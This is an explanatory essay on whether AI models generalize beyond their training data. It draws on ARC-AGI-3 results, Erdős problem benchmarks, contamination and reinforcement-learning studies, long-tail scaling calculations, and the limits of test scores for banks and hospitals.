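With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% even at the lowest setting. Most of its failures on the standard harness therefore came from losing track of its earlier reasoning, not from an inability to work out the games. The same was partly true of its predecessor, Sol, whose score tripled when it could keep its reasoning and compress its history, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports. The adapter arguably gives a fairer comparison with people, since they remember what they were thinking a move ago. The standard harness is arguably fairer for comparisons between companies.

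OpenAI's launch table compares scores from two different harnesses. OpenAI measured Astra's 99.9% with its own harness, but Sol's 7.8% came from the official one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% on the official harness, which is still a very large gain over Sol.

### Adaptation or practice

This record can be read as evidence that models now adapt to new tasks. ARC Prize examined Astra's notes and found that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and used its own shorthand to track objects and plan moves. With the adapter, it needed fewer actions on 96% of the levels than the median successful player in a baseline group of about 500 members of the public. The private games were individually new to it. Dozens of solved games seem to be the critical mass that Chollet asked for in 2024, if his words are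 taken literally.

According to the other reading, developers trained their models on so many generated puzzles and games of the same kind that the training data came to cover the private games in every respect that mattered. Chollet believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-2. In a February 2026 post, quoted in an online discussion with the user intenex, he said he expected models to saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, and that "numbers will go up fast" if the big laboratories targeted it directly "like they did for ARC-2".

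The evidence for the earlier tests is more specific. In its analysis of the 2025 results, ARC Prize reported that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given grids written as numbers and referred in its reasoning to the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers. The prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's training data must have included ARC material, though this doesn't show how much its score depended on that material.

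Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its training data included games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3. The company's statement that its harness changes "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3" is about two settings, not training data. The low action counts don't settle the question either, since a model might need few moves because it learns how new games work quickly or because it has trained on many similar ones.

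Chollet gives his fullest 2026 account in *ARC-AGI-3*, which he co-authored. It argues that models reason well when their training covers the knowledge a task needs and the task gives exact feedback on each attempt. A grid puzzle gives such feedback because a solver can test a candidate rule on the demonstration pairs and see whether it reproduces every square. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes systems that use this feedback to repeatedly revise a program for one puzzle until it fits, a technique it calls a refinement loop. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

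This account still relies on coverage, but of the knowledge a model uses to build a solution rather than of whole tasks. It also makes the testable prediction that models should still do badly on new tasks without feedback on their progress, such as writing guidance for a disease nobody has treated before. ARC-AGI-3 was meant to be difficult partly because its games give little feedback, and Astra's result makes that condition look less strict than it did in March. In a post that Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" and adds that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

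The two readings are also closer than they sound. In Goddard and colleagues' experiments with linear functions, a model trained on a wide enough range of tasks learned a method that worked on tasks far outside that range. Practice on many generated games could have done the same for Astra. Narrow preparation doesn't transfer this way. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness hand-built for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. If practice explains Astra's score, the practice was broad enough to carry over to private games, but we don't know how much further it carries.

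A test in an unannounced format would show whether Astra can adapt to unfamiliar tasks. A laboratory could build 50 tasks that share nothing with ARC-AGI-3 except their difficulty for people, and run Astra on them before publishing a description. A score near 90% would be strong evidence of adaptation, while a score near 20% would suggest that Astra's skill is largely confined to ARC-style games. ARC-AGI-3 was such a test for the models of March 2026, and they failed it, though partly because of the harness. Astra has had no equivalent test, and ARC Prize is still working out what its next benchmark should measure.

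The developer could settle more than outsiders can, because only it has the training data. It could repeat the deletion experiment by training a smaller model twice, with and without puzzle-like games, and running both versions on the private set. Publishing how many such games were in the training data would also help. A published test can't replace the private set, because builders can adjust their systems to it. In July 2026, one custom system on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* had a score of 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, while the best official score on the private ones was about 30%.

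### Problems nobody had solved

A model can't have memorized a solution to a problem that has none, but a problem believed to be unsolved may already have a published solution. In October 2025, as SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts, OpenAI's then vice president of science claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main catalogue of these problems, replied that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. Finding them was useful, but it wasn't evidence that the model had produced anything new.

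Later claims are better supported. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI announced ten results for Astra in August 2026, with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem, and none of the ten had been peer reviewed. Readers also can't tell from a company's published list how many problems the model tried and failed to solve, or what the successes cost.

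Epoch AI built a test to supply those missing numbers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 problems that Bloom chose from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. A model has one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must produce a proof or disproof in Lean. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Astra solved 2 of the 68 and that four other models solved none. If similar problems are equally hard, Astra's true success rate on them could be anywhere from under 1% to about 10%.

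Epoch also let Astra try again with larger budgets and different setups, at a total cost of more than $220,000. Astra solved five problems at least once.

| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
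| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on these five problems and in none of 172 attempts on the others. The outcome depended far more on the problem than on luck. If Astra had been equally likely to solve every problem, its 14 successes would have been spread over more of them. All 68 problems were unsolved, so nobody could have used that fact to predict which five Astra could solve.

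The failures are ambiguous too, because a model could find a proof and still run out of money while writing it in Lean. An OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, about distances between points in the plane, with an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it includes a full proof of a deep result that the 18-page version could cite.

The September score is also out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems, many through OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Among the models Epoch had tested, the latest training cutoff published by a developer was June 2026, before any of these solutions. For models trained later, Epoch can remove the solved problems and compare all models on the rest.

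All this rules out copied answers, but not new combinations of known techniques. Epoch's agent could consult 476,000 papers in pure mathematics, which form about 113 billion pairs. If a proof needs a lemma from one paper and a construction from another, the problem may have stayed open only because nobody had combined them. A model that has learned most of the literature and can test a thousand combinations could find the proof using only published ideas. Some open problems have also had very little attention. Epoch notes that many of Erdős's problems attracted few mathematicians and eventually turned out to be easy, so it asked Bloom to make the selection.

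Two of Astra's results on prime numbers show why earlier effort matters when judging novelty. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra helped reduce it to 186. Astra also improved a term, unchanged for more than 80 years, in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes. Specialists had ample time to try the obvious combinations, so neglect is unlikely to explain this second result. Number theorists would need to read the proofs to judge whether either contains a new idea, because the size of the improvement doesn't show that.

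Much of published mathematics also recombines known techniques. If a first proof counts as interpolation because its ingredients were already in the literature, then most mathematics is interpolation, and the label gives no reason to expect a model to solve a problem easily. The ingredients for many of the 51 problems still open at the end of October may be in the literature too. However, a proof of one famous conjecture wouldn't show that a model can handle whatever is new to it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) treats AI's contributions to research mathematics as an existence proof. These contributions show that such successes can happen, but someone deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know how often they happen.

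### Research questions with the answer withheld

Mathematics also gives unusually exact feedback, which is one of the two conditions in Chollet's account. Feedback in machine learning research is less exact, because an experiment can succeed without answering the question that prompted it. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) turned five conference papers into tests. They gave an AI agent each paper's data, scoring code and baseline methods, withheld its proposed method, and asked the agent to beat the strongest baselines. An agent that did so might have invented a method. But the papers were already public, so if the agent's model was trained after they appeared, its training data might have included the withheld method.

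Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided this problem by using two papers that their authors had submitted to a conference but not yet made public. For each paper, an agent received the research question, six days, $3,000 of access to a language model and computing credits. It could not look up the findings. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, graded its work. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the authors rejected both results.

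Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors who have spent months on one approach may judge another too harshly. In a larger study, other specialists could grade the agents' papers and the authors' own without knowing which was which.

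## Deciding whether more data would fix a failure

When a model fails on some kind of input, its developer can often collect examples of that kind and train again. The model may then succeed on those inputs and still fail on others. Sceptics conclude that broader training data only moves the boundary of competence, which separates inputs where the model's success rate is above a stated level from those where it is below. That may be enough for a bank, which only needs the model to work on its own forms. Whether more data can achieve this depends on why the model fails.

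More data can help when the missing inputs exist and someone can collect them. The tumour detector described earlier did much worse on slides from a hospital with a different stain, and training on slides from that hospital would probably have helped. Varied examples can also sometimes teach a general procedure, which lets the model handle inputs that differ from its training data in one particular way. A model that had really learned long multiplication would no longer fail because a number had too many digits, although it might still fail if the question arrived as a blurred photograph. Sometimes, though, nobody could have known what to collect. No hospital had a scan of a Covid-19 patient in 2018, so no model trained that year could have learned from one. In such a case, the hospital needs a way to detect that the scan is unusual and a person who can take over.

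### A long tail of rare situations

A simple calculation with illustrative assumptions shows how quickly failures fall when developers can collect whatever data are missing. Suppose users bring a model many types of situation, and the k-th most common type makes up a share C/k^s of all use, where C makes the shares add up to one. Suppose also that the training data have the same mix, and that the model handles every type it has seen at least T times and fails on the rest.

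With N training examples, the model sees type k about N × C/k^s times. This reaches T for every type up to rank

K = (N × C/T)^(1/s).

The types beyond K together make up about C × K^(1−s)/(s − 1) of use, so the uncovered share falls in proportion to N^(−(s−1)/s). The table uses T = 10 and s = 1.5, which makes C about 0.38.

| Training examples | Types covered | Share of use not covered |
|---|---|---|
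| 1 million | 1,100 | 2.3% |
| 10 million | 5,300 | 1.1% |
| 100 million | 24,000 | 0.49% |
| 1 billion | 114,000 | 0.23% |

Each tenfold increase in data reduces failures to 10^(−1/3), or about 46%, of their previous level. Halving the failures takes eight times the data, and removing 90% of them takes a thousand times. These figures depend heavily on s. Halving the failures takes four times the data when s = 2, 64 times when s = 1.2, and about 2,000 times when s = 1.1. A bank can estimate s by counting how often each type of request occurs in its own records.

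In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) derived the same exponent for a learner that memorizes every example and fails on anything it has not seen, which corresponds to T = 1. In his model, most of the remaining errors after N training examples come from types with a probability of about 1/N, which appear about once in the training set, so after a tenfold increase in data the typical failure involves a type ten times rarer. Without a long tail, errors fall much faster. With 1,000 equally common types, 37% of inputs belong to unseen types after 1,000 examples, and less than 0.01% do after 10,000. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) draws the same contrast for learning in general, with exponential improvement in a uniform environment and a power law in one with many rare situations.

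Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, apply the idea to skills. They suppose that a network learns each skill or piece of knowledge all at once, after a threshold number of examples that use it, and derive the same formula. To test this model, they trained small networks on 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular digits of a 100-digit binary string contained an odd or even number of ones. The average error fell smoothly with more data, but on any one subtask a network failed below a certain amount of data and succeeded above it. A smooth average can therefore hide a sudden change on the one task a hospital cares about.

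The theory fits real language models less closely. For six models in the Pythia series, Michaud and colleagues found that prediction error fell with the number of parameters to the power −0.083. Under their theory, this means that s = 1.083 and that ten times the data would leave about 84% of the error that more data can remove. But the error on most words fell at several model sizes, which suggests that predicting a word usually takes several skills. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) proposes that networks learn such skills gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts the effect of parameters but usually underestimates how fast the error falls with training steps, so the true figure may be lower than 84%.

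The sharp threshold is also a simplification, since accuracy in the CLIP studies rose gradually with the logarithm of the concept count. But the most important assumption is that examples of one type never help with another.

### Whether examples help beyond their own type

If hidden rules generate the data, a model can cover many types by learning a few rules. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) compares Hutter's memorizing learner with a network trained on such data. The network's error stays high at first, drops steeply once there is enough data to infer the rules, and then levels off. The number of examples needed for the drop scales as v × m^L, where v is the number of symbols, m is the number of ways to rewrite each symbol, and L is the number of levels of rewriting. With ten symbols, five ways to rewrite each as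 a pair, and three levels, this is on the order of 1,250 examples. There are about 780,000 ways to apply the rules, so a learner that had to see each one would need several hundred times as many examples.

To find out which of these descriptions fits a failure, a developer can divide the failing inputs into two groups and add training examples for only one. If only that group improves, each group needs its own examples. If both improve, the model has learned something the groups share, and the developer can test it on a related task to see how far that learning extends.

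Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, ran this experiment on the open-data model Olmo 3. They split each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned the model on duplicates of one half. Some duplicates were exact, and others were "semantic", meaning that the wording differs but learning to solve the duplicate is enough to solve the original. The table gives the accuracy gain on each half in percentage points.

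| Benchmark | Duplicates used in training | Gain on the duplicated half | Gain on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | Exact or semantic | about 20 | about 20 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Exact | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | Exact | 17 | 9 |
| MBPP | Semantic | 2 | 7 |

The model improved on questions it had never seen in any form, so it wasn't just recalling answers. But accuracy on related benchmarks mostly did not improve, a pattern Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalization. Their evidence for this limit is weaker than for the gains. On the detective stories they compared with MuSR, Olmo 3 scored 28%, close to the 24% expected from guessing, so better reasoning might not have shown up in the score. They compared the logic puzzles with a set of science questions.

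Spiesberger and colleagues also searched Olmo 3's data, including a 1% sample of its pretraining text. They found semantic duplicates of every MBPP problem and of 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks. No single standard contamination filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training items were semantic duplicates. Fine-tuning on data with duplicates at that rate still raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points on MuSR questions that had not been duplicated. Fine-tuning on the non-duplicates closest in embedding space produced almost no gain, so closeness in that space did not explain the improvement.

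One could argue, much as Patel did to Chollet, that this hidden kind of interpolation is as good as true generalization if the training data contain a disguised version of every task people want done. That condition may not hold for a hospital's own procedures. Published benchmark problems resemble many exercises on the web, but an internal hospital form may have no counterpart there. Hidden duplicates can therefore raise a model's benchmark score without improving its performance on the hospital's task.

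### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Reinforcement learning can improve a model without anyone collecting worked solutions. The model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If this produces new abilities, a developer can extend a model's competence to kinds of problems for which nobody has written examples.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that it mostly does not. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128, so a large k reveals abilities that a single attempt would usually miss. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters,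 and the tests covered mathematics, programming and reasoning about images.

The models trained with rewards did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as k, the number of attempts, grew. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the larger base model was about 9% ahead at k = 128. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Rewards had made the model more consistent at what it could already do. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's written solutions beat its base at every k, because the new examples extended what it could do.

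With 128 attempts at a mathematics problem, a model could reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest school problems it had solved and found valid reasoning for 24 of them. Their claim that the base model already contains all the trained model's lines of reasoning has less support, because they directly checked the probability the base model assigns to such solutions on only two competition problems.

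Greater consistency is also more useful than the word "sharpening" suggests. Suppose a bank requires 90% accuracy, and training raises a model's success rate on some type of request from 2% to 95%. Training has made the model competent at that type of request by the bank's standard, even though the base model could occasionally get it right. The bank can't run the base model 128 times and pick the correct answer unless it can recognize which answer is correct.

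Other researchers report abilities that the base model lacked. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025) cite work by Yuan and colleagues in which reinforcement learning enabled models to handle new combinations of functions that their base models could not. (Xiang Yue was not an author of the earlier paper.) They also cite ProRL, a method that produced gains on artificial reasoning problems. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) is a response to the earlier paper by Yue and colleagues.

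Zhang, Neubig and Yue suspected that the two sides had tested problems at different distances from the pretraining data. They trained 100-million-parameter models entirely on arithmetic word problems they had generated, and measured difficulty by the number of operations needed. They pretrained the models on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning on 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges. An answer counted as correct only if every step was correct.

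On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved accuracy on single attempts but never pass@128, which agrees with Yue and colleagues. On problems with 11 to 20 operations, training on the 11-to-14 range always improved pass@128, by up to 42%. The gains disappeared when the training problems were so easy that the model had little left to learn, or so hard that it never succeeded and got no reward to learn from.

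Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of the pretraining data came from a second setting, where the same arithmetic might be about teachers in a school instead of animals in a zoo. The pretraining problems in that setting had only two operations. When their share of the data was zero or 0.1%, later reinforcement learning in that setting failed. At 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems there. Zhang and colleagues call this sparse exposure, but 1% of 10 billion tokens is 100 million, and 1% of a ten-trillion-token corpus would be 100 billion. Few rare diseases have nearly that much text written about them. The experiment doesn't establish whether the share or the absolute amount matters.

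Their third comparison added mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model predicts text from a narrower range. Here, that range was problems with 11 to 14 operations. With the same amount of compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to train on problems that a model fails at first but solves when given many attempts, and to choose new ones as it improves.

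This procedure moves the boundary outwards a step at a time. The hardest test problems had twice as many operations as the longest in pretraining, so the experiment can't show whether the model has learned a procedure that works at any length or its limit has only moved from 10 operations to somewhere past 20. A developer could check by testing on problems with 40 and 80 operations. Results from models of this size also may not hold for the largest ones, though the rapid rise in ARC scores is what one would expect if developers had trained on suitable practice games.

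### Bringing every valuable task into the data

Andrew Ho thinks developers will have to collect data for most work that matters. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* reports that he decided to leave OpenAI after eight months, convinced that language models generalize poorly and that most economically important skills hardly appear in existing datasets. He expects AI laboratories to spend more than $100 billion on targeted collection in the coming years. His first products are datasets for everyday laboratory work and for complex analyses in bioinformatics, where he estimates that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol succeed about 30% of the time. Ho will profit if AI laboratories agree with him, but his argument can be judged separately from his motives.

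The long-tail calculation supports collecting targeted data. Increasing a random sample from 1 million to 10 million examples covers only about 4,100 more types, because most of the 9 million new examples repeat common ones. Someone who knew which types were missing could collect ten examples of each, or about 41,000 in all. Targeted collection would therefore be cheaper even if each example cost 200 times as much. However, it requires a list of the missing types, which can't include situations nobody has foreseen.

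Ho himself also points out that a record of how an expert did a job doesn't show whether other ways of doing it would have turned out well or badly. A checking program for reinforcement learning needs this information. A program can test computer code in seconds, but it may take months to see whether a manager handled a dispute well.

Adam Hunt, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks this difference is already making models more specialized. According to The Decoder, he argues that models keep improving at programming and complex mathematics because answers there are easy to check, while their writing and simple logic stagnate or get worse. He is only about 40% confident in this, and he accepts that combining specialized models might still produce something more general.

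Hunt claims that some skills are getting worse, which is different from saying that models improve unevenly. If Hunt is right, a bank can't assume that a newer model will handle everything its predecessor handled. It should keep a fixed set of its own cases, including easy ones, and run them on every new version before switching. Publishing the results across several generations would also help settle whether the claim is true.

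### Using tools, or changing the method

A system can also get what it lacks from outside the model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, argue that there is a "parameter coverage ceiling", meaning that no practical change to a model's weights would let it handle some inputs. Their examples include facts that appeared after training or in private documents, which the weights can't contain, and some exact calculations, such as multiplying very long numbers, which the model may be unable to perform. A system can look up such facts with a search engine and use a calculator for the multiplication.

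The point about facts is secure. The point about calculation relies partly on multiplication experiments from 2023, which used models that are now outdated, and Wang and colleagues describe their argument as a sketch. They also acknowledge that their formal result is true by design. The result is that tools extend what a system can handle when they supply something the weights lack, and it doesn't establish how often a system will detect that it needs a tool.

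That rate matters a lot. Suppose a bank's assistant gets 1,000 questions, 100 of which it can't answer from its weights. If it detects 60 of these, and searching produces the right answer to 50, then 50 failures remain. Ten of them follow a search that someone can inspect, while the other 40 look like ordinary answers.

The definition from Wang and colleagues therefore requires more than access to tools. A system must diagnose how an input is unusual, choose between responses, be able to use outside resources, and check the result, trying again if the check fails. A question about yesterday's news calls for a search, and one about an unfamiliar medical image may call for a specialist. Wang and colleagues concede that searches can return the wrong documents, that errors can build up over several steps, and that many existing systems don't meet the definition. Tools still depend on what a document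 collection covers, but a bank can update that collection every day without retraining a model.

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks some problems require a different method. His 2026 position paper, "LLMs can't jump", uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between deduction, which derives conclusions from premises; induction, which finds regularities in data; and abduction, which proposes an explanation for what someone has observed. According to the summary in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026), he argues that language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for inventing the axioms from which a deduction starts. His case study is a thought experiment in physics, in which imagining a bodily sensation led to a new axiom. He suggests joining language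 models to world models, which are simulations where a system can act and see what would have happened otherwise.

*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) reports that Farmer disputes the need for bodily experience and that Gangloff denies that the "jump" is a single ability. The paper proposes a test that avoids both disputes. It needs only a problem with a default answer that a program can compute, and a rule that certifies this answer as wrong. Such a test could show whether a model can abandon the default answer, but not whether it could have founded a new theory.

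Even if Zahavy is right, few of the failures that worry a hospital require new axioms to fix. A tumour detector that fails on a new stain needs different training slides or a colour correction. His argument matters more to someone who hopes a model will explain a disease nobody understands. In that case, more examples of known explanations might not help, and searching existing documents can't retrieve an idea nobody has had.

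### What a good test score assures

A model's accuracy on the kinds of inputs it was trained on is a poor guide to its accuracy on others. *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, 2026) describes a network trained on over 3 million wildlife photographs from 18 studies across the United States. It identified about 97% of animals correctly within its training domain, but its accuracy fell to as low as about 36% on other collections from the same region. The network dates from 2020 and 36% is the worst case, so the drop for a current foundation model could be much smaller. But the 97% result did not reveal the drop, which happened even though the training data were plentiful and came from more than one site.

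Besides the test score, a buyer needs to know the model's accuracy on unfamiliar inputs and the share of inputs in actual use that are unfamiliar. As an illustration, the table applies the wildlife figures to a model with 97% accuracy on familiar inputs and 36% on unfamiliar ones.

| Share of unfamiliar inputs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1% | 96.4% |
| 10% | 90.9% |
| 30% | 78.7% |

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray conclude that the only true evaluation for a particular use is a test on data from that use. They ask researchers to publish the images behind their accuracy figures and to provide tools that let others test a model on their own labelled images. Their examples do not justify their broader suggestion that most, if not all, measures of transferability are severely misleading outside tightly constrained settings. A test on several unfamiliar collections would have revealed the wildlife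 network's weakness, though it could not have predicted the exact accuracy at the next site.

Failures outside the covered region can also be hard to notice. Geekweek's *Złudzenie inteligencji. Modele AI nie radzą sobie w prawdziwym świecie* reports O'Shea-Wheller's point that people sometimes discover a failure only after it has done considerable damage, and Murray's warning that a wildlife model may work badly while seeming very sure. Bhatia's puzzle solver had the same fault. A bank that reviews the answers its model marks as uncertain should therefore also check a random sample of the confident ones.

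The bank can estimate how often unforeseen requests will arrive, even though it can't predict what they will be. In a standard estimate due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the bank divides the number of request types seen exactly once by the total number of requests. If 150 types occur once each among 10,000 requests, about 1.5% of the next requests will be of a type the bank has never seen. The estimate depends on how finely the bank divides requests into types, and it assumes that future requests come from the same mix as past ones.

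Using a model can change that mix. Staff who see it handle routine loans correctly may start giving it unusual ones, customers may learn to ask for things that a human clerk would have refused to discuss, and fraudsters will look for requests that it gets wrong. Based on the wildlife figures, a rise in unfamiliar inputs from 1% to 10% would increase the error rate from 3.6% to 9.1% even if the model didn't change, and accuracy on the old test set would still be 97%.

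The bank therefore needs to keep sampling current requests and having people check the answers. The sample must also be large enough that it is likely to include unfamiliar types of request. If these make up 0.5% of requests, a random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 1,000 has less than a 1% chance.
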